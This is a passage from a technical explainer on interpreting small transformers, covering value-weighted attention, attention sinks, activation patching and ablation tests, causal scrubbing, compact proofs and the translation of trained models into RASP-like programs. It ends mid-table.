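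Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each contribution, $A_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of the weight alone. Elhage and colleagues plot a similar quantity they call value-weighted attention, but they use the length of the value vector before the output matrix $W_O$ acts on it. $W_O$ can shrink some vectors more than others, so the version with $f$ is safer.

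The rows of a value-weighted map don't sum to 1, so we have to divide each row by its total before calculating an APM. A row of tiny contributions can then look the same as a row of large ones, so the totals are worth keeping too.

The correction made a big difference in BERT, an older language model with 12 layers of 12 heads in the version Kobayashi and colleagues studied. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that many of BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the separators between passages, but that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators generally contributed little, because the heads that attended to them most tended to copy the shortest vectors from them. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

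BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but a word's frequency had almost no relationship with its average attention weight, so ordinary attention maps would not show this effect.

### What the length leaves out

Value-weighted maps omit the direction of each contribution, so they can't show when contributions cancel. In the balanced bracket pair from the previous section, weights of 0.2 and 0.1 on values of 3 and −6 gave contributions of 0.6 and −0.6. Both brackets would be equally bright in a value-weighted map, although together they add nothing to the output.

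A large component shared by all the vectors can also hide the differences that carry information. Suppose a head copies 10.1 from every even number and 9.9 from every odd number. Weighting the attention map by these lengths barely changes it. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the target receives about 10 wherever the head attends, and only the small difference from 10 shows whether the source was even or odd. We could subtract 10 from every value before measuring, but a source with a value of zero would then appear to contribute a lot, so the right baseline depends on the head.

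The target may also receive a long vector that no later layer uses. If the output layer reads only the second entry of a two-entry vector, a contribution of (3, 0) can't affect the answer, but a contribution of (0, 1) can. When nothing comes between the head and the output layer, we can calculate how far each source raises the score of the correct answer above that of a particular wrong one:

$$A_{ij}\, u^\top f(x_j)$$

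Here $u$ is the output layer's weight vector for the correct answer minus its weight vector for the wrong one. The results can be negative, so they show when contributions cancel. This method doesn't work if an MLP processes the head's output first, because the MLP's response to one contribution can depend on all the others.

### Why a head may need an attention sink

Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a head with no information to move must still attend somewhere. It can keep its output near zero by attending to a position whose value vector is close to zero. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that accurate models must do this on one simple task.

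Each sequence in the task begins with a start marker, and one later token is the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of all tokens after the start marker, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero. The actual tokens are vectors of random numbers and type flags, but a simplified version with one number per token shows the idea.

| Position | Token | Required output |
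|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 (trigger) | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 |

At position 3, the head has to output zero, and it can get approximately zero by putting all its weight on the start marker. The marker's value must already be approximately zero, because position 1 can attend only to itself and also has to output zero. The head can't use the 2 and the 4 instead. Their values can't be zero, because the output at the trigger depends on both numbers, and the head can't rely on them to cancel, because the numbers are random.

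Ran-Milo turns this argument into two theorems:

- **One layer:** If the model's largest possible error is small enough, then on almost every input, every position except the trigger puts nearly all its weight on the start marker. We can bring this weight as close to 1 as we like by requiring a smaller error.
- **Several layers:** If the error is small enough, then on almost every input with at least one token between the start marker and the trigger, nearly all the weight falls on the marker at some ordinary position in at least one layer. The theorem doesn't say which layer or position.

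The theorems cover attention-only models with one head per layer and no residual connections or MLPs. A model with an MLP might copy something unwanted through the head and remove it afterwards, so we can't assume that every accurate transformer needs a sink on this task.

Ran-Milo also tested whether the softmax was responsible. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero, leaves positive scores unchanged, and divides by the number of visible positions other than the start marker. Its weights don't have to sum to 1, so a head can output zero by giving every position zero weight. Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer model with ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly without putting any weight on the marker at ordinary positions.

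The trained models behaved as the theory predicts. On 1,000 test sequences of 16 tokens, a one-layer softmax model put almost all its weight on the start marker at every position except the trigger. A model with ReLU attention put almost none there and was about as accurate. Training continued until the largest error in a batch was below 0.01, so this comparison shows that both kinds of attention can learn the task, but not that they learn it equally fast.

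Larger models with residual connections gave similar results. All the heads in a two-layer, two-head softmax model had strong sinks. In a four-layer, four-head model, at least one head in the last layer had no sink, though others did. No heads in the ReLU versions had sinks.

Heads like this exist in large language models. Ran-Milo describes one that Barbero and colleagues found in Google's Gemma 7B. It responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

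A value-weighted map of the one-layer softmax model would be dark except at the trigger, where the head affects the output. But not every bright first column is a sink. The start marker in the bracket-counting construction carries information the model needs, and so do the commas in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model.

### What a position holds after one layer

Even if a head receives a large contribution from a source position, the information may have come from other positions, as with the digit pairs stored for later use in multiplication. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can affect a later one, by changing its queries, its keys or its values. Changing the values does not affect the later head's attention map.

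*InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) assigns each position an information set, which lists the input positions whose tokens might be recoverable from its residual stream. Before the first layer, each set contains only the position itself. When a head attends by content, the target position's set gains the whole set of the source position with the highest attention weight. Separate rules cover heads that attend to fixed positions and heads that read from the entire sequence.

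In the example, the model gets four two-entry vectors and must find the lowest dot product of any pair. The model has two layers with one head each and no causal mask. In the first layer, each position attends to the vector whose dot product with its own vector is lowest.

| Position | Vector | First-layer source | Dot product | Information set after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1) | 3 | −1 | {1, 3} |
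| 2 | (0.7, 0.7) | 4 | −0.77 | {2, 4} |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | {1, 3} |
| 4 | (−0.2, −0.9) | 3 | −0.9 | {3, 4} |

In the second layer, an extra position called the classification token collects the answer by attending to the position whose set contains the lowest-scoring pair. Positions 1 and 3 tie. In the example, the token attends to position 1, so the token's set becomes {1, 3}. The second-layer map has a single bright cell at position 1, although the answer also depends on the vector at position 3. The sets show how the model could use information from both positions while attending only to position 1 in this layer.

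However, an information set shows only what a position could contain. Position 3 is in the set for position 1 because of a high attention weight, but the head may still copy nothing useful from it. The sets can also leave out sources that matter, because the rule for content searches keeps only the source with the highest weight, and a source with a small weight and a long vector can matter more.

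A head may also mix information in a way that later layers cannot undo. Yu and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head model to add up the first three of ten vectors. Its classification token gave each of the three a weight of 1/3, so its information set is {1, 2, 3}. But the head passes on only their average, which is all the task requires. If the vectors were single numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 2, 2, 2 would have the same average, so no later layer could recover the original three from it.

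We can check what a position contains by trying to recover the source's token from the position's residual stream. Yu and colleagues did this for two-layer models trained on 64-token sequences for a task that required six separate searches. For each first-layer head, they fitted one linear map to recover the token with the highest attention weight and another to recover the token with the second-highest. The table shows the error relative to the token's squared length for a model with six heads per layer, where 0 means perfect recovery.

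| Token | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weight | 0.32 to 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Second-highest attention weight | 0.38 to 0.53 | 0.41 to 0.42 |

Training made the token with the highest attention weight easy to recover but barely helped with the second-highest, which supports the rule of following only the highest weight. The result was weaker in models with five first-layer heads, one fewer than the number of searches. In one of these models, the error for the highest-weighted token fell only to between 0.17 and 0.24. A linear map can't recover information the model stores in a more complicated form, and recovering a token doesn't show that any later layer uses it.

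### The elliptic-curve transformer

The clearest mismatch between attention and influence in a small model comes from number theory. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained two-layer models with four heads per layer and about 500,000 parameters to classify elliptic curves, which have equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, as rank 0 or rank 1. Rank 0 curves have finitely many points with rational coordinates, while rank 1 curves have infinitely many.

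The input for each curve is a list of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces. For most primes $p$, the trace $a_p$ is $p + 1$ minus the number of points on the curve modulo $p$. The data covered 62,298 curves. Averaged over 50 random seeds, the models classified 98.7% of rank 0 curves and 99.5% of rank 1 curves correctly.

A classification token collects the information and produces the answer. In the first layer, 198 of the 200 heads across all 50 models attended more strongly from this token to prime positions than to composite ones. This makes sense because the traces at prime positions determine all the others. For example, the trace at position 22 is the product of the traces at 2 and 11.

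Konda then examined one representative model with activation patching, replacing the residual stream at one position in a rank 1 run with its value from a rank 0 run. An effect of 1 means the patch moved the output all the way to the rank 0 run's output. The table compares the average effects at some positions with the attention weights in one first-layer head.

| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
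|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect of any position but received very little attention. Position 11 had the highest attention weight in the table but wasn't among the ten positions with the largest effects. Three composite positions were in the top ten despite receiving negligible attention.

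This is good evidence against ranking the primes by their brightness in that head's map. It's weaker evidence that attention as a whole is misleading, because the weights come from only one of the model's eight heads. Another head might attend to position 31, or this head might copy a vector with a large norm from it. A value-weighted map of every head would test both possibilities.

There is also a reason to doubt the patching result for position 11. Konda found that some of the most informative neurons in the second layer's MLP add up the prime traces with weights close to those in the Mestre-Nagao sum, a formula for estimating rank. Those weights are proportional to $\log p / p$. Traces can be as large as $2\sqrt{p}$, so a prime's typical contribution should be roughly proportional to $\log p/\sqrt{p}$, which is 0.72 for 11 and 0.62 for 31. By this estimate, 11 should contribute slightly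 more than 31, which would justify the attention on position 11 and make its small patching effect the surprising result.

Repeated information could be part of the reason. Patching position 11 leaves the old traces in place at ten other multiples of 11 in the input, while patching position 31 leaves them at only three other multiples of 31. The model may have more ways to recover the original trace for 11 than for 31. However, it attends little to most composite positions, so this may not explain much.

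The map does support the broader conclusion that the model relies mainly on prime positions, since seven of the ten largest effects were at primes.

### The 2019 dispute over attention

Researchers argued about mismatches like this in 2019, mostly in work on natural language. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reviews the dispute. Those who found attention informative could cite heads with recognisable functions. For example, Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that linked verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and pronouns to the people they referred to.

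Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction, so the observed weights weren't the only possible explanation. Serrano and Smith found that attention agreed only weakly with gradient-based importance measures, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each input. They also found that removing tokens with high attention often made little difference to the output.

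According to the review, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied by distinguishing plausible explanations, which look sensible to a person, from faithful ones, which describe what the model really does. An attention map can therefore be useful to a reader without being faithful. The review adopts neither extreme and treats attention maps as a good source of hypotheses.

Jain and Wallace's objection applies even to the smallest models. In the worked example from the first section, the three values were 5, 8 and 3. A head can output 5 by putting all its weight on the 5, or by putting 0.4 on the 8 and 0.6 on the 3. It can output 8 only by putting all its weight on the 8, because the other values are smaller. The objection is therefore strongest when a mixture of other values could produce the same output as the correct one.

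When there are more positions than vector entries, other attention weights that give the same output are almost unavoidable. In Mahajne and Moldwin's model, the last of eight positions has eight attention weights, but the head's output has only two entries. Keeping the output fixed puts two conditions on the weights, and a third is that they sum to 1. That leaves at least five independent ways to change the weights without changing the output, although some of the possible changes may be tiny.

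We impose these alternative weights from outside. The model's own queries and keys still produce only one map for each input, and that map correctly shows how the head calculated its output. The bracket models of Wen and colleagues are a more serious problem for interpretation, because training itself produced different maps for the same task.

Serrano and Smith's objection also applies to tiny models, where short value vectors, attention sinks and positions that mix information from several tokens can all make attention a poor guide to importance. But disagreements between attention and importance measures are easier to resolve on synthetic tasks. With natural text, researchers had to compare attention with another uncertain estimate of importance. In the moving-window sum, we know that changing either of the two inputs must change the correct answer, so we can check both the attention map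 and the importance measure against the task.

Comparing an attention map with the set of correct source positions also tests plausibility more strictly than checking whether the bright cells look sensible, but even a high APM doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

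## Which interventions show that a route is used?

Showing that a route is used usually takes more than one intervention. Blocking the route shows whether the model needs it, and sending different information along it shows whether that information changes the answer. These tests can give conflicting results, especially when a second route carries the same information. Both act on a trained model, unlike Gopalani and Hu's interventions, which changed how fast a model learned.

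### Four tests on a copying model

In the earlier example of copying 7 2 9, position 4 has to read the 2 from position 1 once the model has written the 7. Suppose one head puts 0.84 of its weight on position 1 and 0.04 on each of the other four visible positions.

The simplest test removes that one weight. If we set the score for position 1 to minus infinity before the softmax, the other four positions get 0.25 each. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax would instead leave a row that sums to 0.16, so the head's output could also shrink to a size that later layers never received in training. In a model with one layer and one head, the answer will get worse because nothing else can bring the 2 to the target. The test is more informative in a model with more heads or layers. If the model still outputs 2, either this head wasn't contributing or another route supplied the digit. If the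 output is wrong, the model probably needed the route, but the extra weight on the 7 and the 9 may also have contributed to the error. Moving the removed weight to the separator instead would help to rule that out.

We can also replace the whole row with one from an ideal map, which gives position 1 a weight of 1. If the model still copies correctly, it didn't need the stray weights. If it fails, the ideal map has left out something useful, as it would in the bracket-counting construction if we forgot the start marker that supplies the length. We can instead use the average map over many inputs. If the model still works, it doesn't need its routing to change with the input. Both replacements show which maps the rest of the model can work with, but the model may normally use a different one.

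The third test swaps the map and the values separately, using a second input with the correct source at a different position. If the list is 5 8 3 6, position 4 holds the separator and the next output is 5, so the correct source is position 0.

| Map taken from | Values taken from | Position the head mainly reads | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 2 9 | 7 2 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 8 3 6 | 7 2 9 | 0 | 7 |
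| 7 2 9 | 5 8 3 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 8 3 6 | 5 8 3 6 | 0 | 5 |

The two middle rows are the most convincing because 7 and 8 are wrong answers for both inputs, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce exactly those digits. If swapping the map changes nothing, the answer doesn't depend on where this head attends. If swapping the values changes nothing, the head may be attending to the right position without copying anything the model uses.

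The last test is activation patching at the source. We run the model on 7 5 9 and copy its activations at position 1 into the run on 7 2 9, which should change the output from 2 to 5. But replacing the vector that enters the first layer is the same as editing the input, so any model that copies correctly would output 5, whichever route it uses. To test one head's route, we must replace only the value that head reads from position 1. In a two-layer model, we can also replace the residual stream at position 1 after the first layer. If the output stays at 2, the first layer has probably already moved the digit elsewhere, as the multiplication model did with its digit pairs.

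### Necessary, sufficient and backup routes

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two directions of patching, noising and denoising. Noising inserts values from a corrupted run into a clean one, and the patches that break the behaviour show what is necessary for it. Denoising inserts values from a clean run into a corrupted one, and the patches that restore the behaviour show what is sufficient for it.

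The results differ when several routes combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of combination as logic gates.

| Combination | Example | Corrupt one route | Restore one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: the model needs both | Two heads each fetch one number for a sum | The answer breaks | The answer stays wrong |
| OR: either is enough | Two heads copy the same digit | The answer survives | The answer recovers |
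| ADDER: the contributions add up | Two heads each raise the right answer's score | The score falls partway | The score rises partway |

The paper proves that noising and denoising both find complete ADDER gates, but of the two, only noising finds complete AND gates and only denoising finds complete OR gates. It therefore makes sense to run both.

A backup route can hide the effect of removing another route when either one is enough to produce the right answer, as in an OR gate. Suppose two heads each add 5 to the score for the correct digit, and the best wrong digit has a score of 3. The correct digit leads by 7. Removing either head reduces the lead to 2, so accuracy doesn't change and each head looks unnecessary. Removing both makes the answer wrong. Measuring the lead instead of accuracy would reveal each head's effect in this example. But a head in a later layer may copy the digit only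 when the first head fails to, in which case removing the first head would hardly change the lead.

This is easier to check in tiny models because they have fewer pairs of heads to remove. A model with four heads has only six pairs, while GPT-2 small, an older language model, has 144 heads and 10,296 pairs.

The replacement values matter too. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score text, warns that setting a component to zero necessarily takes the model outside its normal range. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupting an input by replacing tokens with similar ones, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods push models into abnormal behaviour. Similar tokens are easy to find in a copying task, since changing the 2 to a 5 gives another ordinary input.

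*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds two useful controls. One takes the patch from an input with the same rule but different random tokens, so any effect that remains can't depend on the particular tokens. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the suspected circuit. An effect counts as evidence for the circuit only if it is larger than the effects in both controls.

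### A diffuse layer that adds nothing

A layer that spreads its attention widely may be pooling information or doing nothing useful. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) used patching to find out which.

Their models read groups of three symbols. One symbol stands for a cause, either plus or minus, and the other two for its effects. Each effect matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the group uses. The symbols come in random order, so the model often has to predict the cause from its effects. When the match probability is 0.8, one plus effect makes the odds 4 to 1 that the cause is plus, two make them 16 to 1, and a plus and a minus cancel out.

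Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 models, each with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. In each model, one layer had sparse attention and the other had diffuse attention. The sparse layer was the first in 31 models and the second in 14.

They then compared pairs of runs in which the current group was the same except for its latest symbol. At that symbol's position, they replaced a layer's attention output in the base run with its output from the donor run. If $\ell$ is the list of scores for all possible next tokens, the share of the difference that the patch recovers is

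$$R = \frac{(\ell_{\text{patch}} - \ell_{\text{base}}) \cdot (\ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}})}{\lVert \ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

An $R$ of 1 means that the patch carries the entire distinction between the two runs, and 0 means that it carries none.

Patching the sparse layer recovered a large share of the distinction, while patching the diffuse layer recovered almost none. Patching both recovered no more than patching the sparse layer alone, so there was no evidence that the diffuse layer mattered in combination with it. The rest of the distinction travelled through the skip connection, which carries the target's own vector past the attention step. Patching the skip connection alone recovered 0.469.

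So the diffuse layer adds no information about the latest symbol. It could still supply something that is the same in both runs, such as a constant that later layers depend on. The patch would not detect this, because it would replace the constant with an identical copy. Removing the layer would test for it.

Even the sparse layer's map doesn't show how the model weighs the evidence. Its attention pattern depends only on position, and the layer roughly averages the symbols seen so far. Two "plus" effects average to about the same value as one, so the average gives the direction of the evidence but not the amount. Most of the extra confidence after two matching effects comes from the final normalisation step. The residual stream vector is shorter after two effects than after one, so rescaling it to a standard size magnifies the evidence more.

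Mohammadpour and Franke tested this account by pushing the residual stream in the direction that represents "plus", just after the sparse attention layer. This changed the prediction for the cause, as expected, and also changed the prediction for the unseen effect by about the amount Bayes's rule requires. For example, if each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8 and the cause is plus with probability 0.8, the unseen effect should be plus with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A push that merely disturbed the model probably wouldn't have kept the two predictions consistent.

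### Twenty-three edges and four algorithms

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) ablated every connection in a two-layer model. The model has to predict the next state in a sequence generated by a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states, and the training sequences come from a fixed set of chains.

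They drew the model as a graph with 23 edges. Two edges supply the first attention layer's query and key, and two supply the first MLP. The second attention layer's query and key can each take input from the token, the first attention layer and the first MLP, which adds six edges. The second MLP also has six inputs, and the output layer has seven.

Keeping the query and key inputs separate helps because ablating an edge into either one changes only the attention map. This applies a version of the copying example's third test to one edge at a time.

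Gibson and colleagues ablated edges by replacing the vector each one carries with its average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the edges whose normalised importance was above 0.25. Next they ablated all the other edges at once to see whether the kept edges were sufficient, and tried adding and removing single edges. These tests changed three of the four circuits. In one of them, an edge that had passed the threshold was unnecessary, and an edge that had missed it improved the predictions significantly.

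The four circuits correspond to four ways of predicting the next state.

| What the prediction uses | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| How often each state occurs in the sequence | Averages the whole sequence | Not needed |
| How often each state has followed the current one | Reads the previous state | Finds the states that followed earlier copies of the current one |
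| The training chain that best fits the state frequencies | Averages the whole sequence | Not part of the main route |
| The training chain that best fits the transitions | Reads the previous state | Averages information about all the transitions |

The second row describes an induction head, but its second layer gets its query and key mainly through the first MLP, instead of directly from the current token and the first attention layer. The attention map could look the same either way.

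In the last row, the second layer's attention is diffuse, much like that of the idle layer in Mohammadpour and Franke's models, so you couldn't tell the two layers apart by how spread out their attention is. But this second layer carries essential information. When Gibson and colleagues replaced its output with the output from a sequence generated by a different chain, the model predicted the next state using the other chain's transition probabilities.

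The circuits come from representative models trained on 1,024 chains for the two generalising algorithms and on 32 for the two that memorise chains. In models that had memorised 64 or 128 chains, the circuit for the last row needed significantly more edges to recover the model's performance, although swapping the second layer's output still worked. The same algorithm can therefore have a sparse circuit in one model and a much denser one in another.

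### When an ablation removes the wrong thing

All of this assumes that the code removes what the researcher meant to remove. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang (2026), not the Huang whose team turns transformers into programs, found a case where it didn't. The audit used GPT-2 small, which isn't tiny at 124 million parameters, but the copying task is similar to the tasks in this field. The model sees four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth.

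An existing program had mistakenly zeroed a slice of the output of $W_O$, the matrix that mixes the results from all the heads before they are added to the residual stream. Each head has its own slice of the input to $W_O$, but not of the output.

Suppose two heads output the numbers 3 and 5, and $W_O$ turns them into their sum and difference, 8 and −2. Removing the first head means replacing the 3 with 0 before applying $W_O$, which gives 5 and −5. Zeroing the first output of $W_O$ instead gives 0 and −2, which removes neither head because the −2 still depends on both.

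Huang measured the effect of every head with both methods. The results had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap. The correlation was also close to zero in a second model, DistilGPT2. This problem can occur in a two-head model but not in a transformer with one head per layer, because there the head's slice is the entire output.

Huang's other checks are good practice for models of any size:

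- Run a small test to confirm that the code zeroes the chosen head's slice, leaves the others alone, and restores the original output when switched off.
- Measure the log-probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the examples in a separate arithmetic task. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and near 100% it can miss a large loss of confidence.
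- Choose the important heads on one set of examples and measure their effect on another.
- Compare them with randomly chosen heads, including heads from the same layers.

With the corrected method, removing a chosen head lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 in the held-out examples. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the chosen heads.

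It was less clear that the heads were specific to copying. Removing them affected copying more than arithmetic, but 7.8% of random draws showed at least as large a difference, and this rose to 27.4% when Huang repeated the experiment with more examples. The effect may partly reflect general disruption. Huang also notes that zeroing a head gives later layers an unfamiliar input, and didn't test mean or resampled replacements.

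A model with four heads doesn't have enough heads for a thousand random draws. It would be more useful to train many copies from different seeds and check whether heads with the same attention pattern have the same effect.

### Scrubbing a bracket classifier

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation instead of one head or edge. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes it as a form of ablation that should preserve the model's behaviour if the explanation is correct. If the explanation implies that a component uses only one feature of the input, we replace the component's output with its output on a random input that shares that feature.

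The researchers applied this to a three-layer model with two heads per layer that decides whether a string of round brackets is balanced. In their explanation, a first-layer head attends about equally to its own position and everything to its right, which gives the proportion of opening brackets there. The MLPs use this proportion to check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and whether opening brackets ever outnumber closing ones when reading from the right. Two later heads carry the result of the first check to the position where the model answers, and another head carries the result of the second.

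If the outputs of the first two heads depend only on whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, then on the string `(())` we can replace them with the outputs from `()()`, or even from `))((`. With this version of the explanation, the scrubbed model recovered 88% of the loss, on a scale where the original model scores 100% and a model with randomly shuffled outputs scores 0%. When the researchers added the condition that the string must start with an opening bracket, which rules out swaps with strings like `))((`, the score rose to 93%. It would have been hard to tell from the 88% alone that the explanation was missing a condition.

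A more detailed explanation, which also covered how the later heads get their information, recovered 72%, but the scrubbed model's loss was still 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a 26% chance would have a loss of only 0.57. The percentage is high because the shuffled baseline gives confident wrong answers, which raise its loss to 4.30.

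In a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, the main post about the method, one of the researchers said their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. These scores seem most useful for comparing two explanations of the same model on the same data.

### Proving that the explanation is enough

Scrubbing draws random replacements, so it can miss rare inputs on which the explanation fails. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head models without MLPs to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

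The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 11, 10, 10, 10, the 11 gets a weight of 0.53 and the three 10s together get 0.47, so the model should narrowly choose 11 if it copies both numbers equally strongly.

The source's position hardly affects accuracy. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the QK circuit that depends on it, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

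"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" turns an explanation into a proof by assuming that every part of the model left unexplained harms accuracy as much as possible, which it calls a pessimal ablation. The model is guaranteed at least the accuracy that remains. The table shows the average guarantee for three of the paper's 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
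|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Check the QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path separately | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |

The first proof gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the model, so a high guarantee isn't by itself evidence for an explanation. The second is more impressive because its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower and it needs about four million times fewer operations, which is possible only because the model splits into those parts.

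A low guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, though. Small unexplained parts may cause little error in practice, but the proof has to assume that they all cause as much as possible at once. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors compound quickly across components, which is a serious obstacle to using the method on larger models.

### Predicting mistakes

We can also test an explanation by using it to predict errors on inputs nobody has tried. Quirke and Barez used theirs to predict which chains of carries their addition model would get wrong.

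One experiment used the weights of small attention-only transformers to predict which repeated text they would handle badly. The models read a six-letter block, such as ABCDEF, repeated four times. In their weights, the direct path from the input token to the output lowers the score of the current letter, so the models should do badly when a letter occurs twice in a row. On blocks such as AABBCC, the loss rose from 1.40 to 2.31 in a two-layer model and from 1.24 to 2.31 in a one-layer model whose keys were modified to let it match the preceding letter.

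The prediction was right, but the reason given for it may be only partly right. In AABBCC, an A is sometimes followed by another A and sometimes by a B, so a head that matches one letter could not reliably predict the next letter even without the direct path. Removing the direct path and measuring the loss again would separate the two causes.

A second prediction distinguished the two models. Their losses on ordinary strings were similar, but their circuits suggested that they would differ on a string containing two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF. The two-layer model should continue by returning to the first block, and the one-layer model by repeating the second. The two-layer model clearly matched the prediction, with a loss of 0.73 when the string continued with the first block and 6.42 when it continued with the second. The one-layer model's loss was lower for the second block,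 as predicted, but only slightly, at 0.73 against 0.99 for the first.

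## Can the routing be written out as a program?

The routing in some small transformers can be written out as a program, and most of the work is automatic. Huang and colleagues converted trained models into short programs whose lines correspond to attention heads, MLPs and the output layer. Each line is a rule that applies to every input, whereas an attention map shows where a head attended on one input.

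### Rewriting the weights

The programs are written in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect of RASP. In D-RASP, `select` gives each pair of target and source a score, whereas the original `select` only marks a source or doesn't. `aggregate` then adds up the scores for one head, applies the softmax and averages the values, as attention does. An `element_wise_op` line represents an MLP, and a `project` line turns a variable into scores for the next token.

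Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token and the position number at each place. The full translation of a one-layer, one-head model has 13 lines. Four are `select` lines, one for each term of the attention score (token-token, token-position and so on). Two `aggregate` lines collect tokens and positions with the resulting weights, one line represents the MLP, and five `project` lines compute output scores. The last line adds up these scores to make the prediction.

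Huang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact if layer normalisation is linear, because the parts of the residual stream then stay separate. Trained models meet this condition only approximately, if at all. The researchers therefore replace layer normalisation's variable rescaling with learned fixed factors while simplifying the program, and check how much the predictions change.

### From 16 million lines to three

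The number of lines grows exponentially with depth because every head makes a new version of every variable it can read. With four heads, the two starting variables become ten after the first attention step. The method also tries to split the MLP into a separate function for each input, which doubles the total to 20. Each further layer multiplies the total by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables. Each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, so that layer's four heads need 16 million.

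One of the tasks is to find the most frequent symbol in a string. A one-layer model with four heads translates into 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer into 16,201,616. Both shrink to the same three lines:

- `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)`
- `logits1 = project(a1)`
- `prediction = softmax(logits1)`

There is no `select` line, so the attention is uniform and `a1` holds each symbol's share of the string. The symbol with the largest share gets the highest score.

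The method uses causal pruning, which resembles the edge ablations of Gibson and colleagues. It learns which connections to keep by penalising both the number of connections and any change in the model's output. A learned constant replaces what each removed connection carried. The method first prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs, then divides only the remaining ones into separate paths and then into pairs of queries and keys, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

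It then tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations, such as "the key equals the query". If no operation fits a table, it pushes the table's numbers towards zero and whole values to make them easier to read.

Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the original model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. A single different token anywhere in the answer counts as a mismatch. They try several penalties and keep the shortest program that passes.

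This test is strict about each input but gives weaker evidence about the algorithm. If a model is almost always right, any correct program will almost always match it, even one with different routing. The evidence that the program reflects the model comes from the pruning, which keeps only connections the model already has. The later clean-up weakens that evidence somewhat, because it adjusts the remaining numbers to do well on the task. A stronger test would change the same intermediate variable in the program and the model and compare their answers.

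### A copying program, line by line

The clearest example comes from a model with two layers and one head per layer, trained to copy lists with no repeated tokens. Leaving out some special rules for markers, its program is:

| Line | Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))` | Picks the position just before the target |
| 2 | `a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)` | Stores the previous token at each position |
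| 3 | `s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))` | Picks the position whose stored token matches the target's token |
| 4 | `a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)` | Fetches the token at that position |
| 5 | `logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))` | Raises the score of the fetched token |
| 6 | `logits2 = project(op=(out==EOS))` | Gives the end marker a fixed score |
| 7 | `prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2)` | Predicts the next token |

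Lines 1 and 3 are the two attention maps before the softmax. Suppose the sequence is a start marker, 7 2 9, a separator and then the copy, with positions numbered from 0.

| Target position | Token there | First head reads (line 1) | Second head reads (line 3) | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
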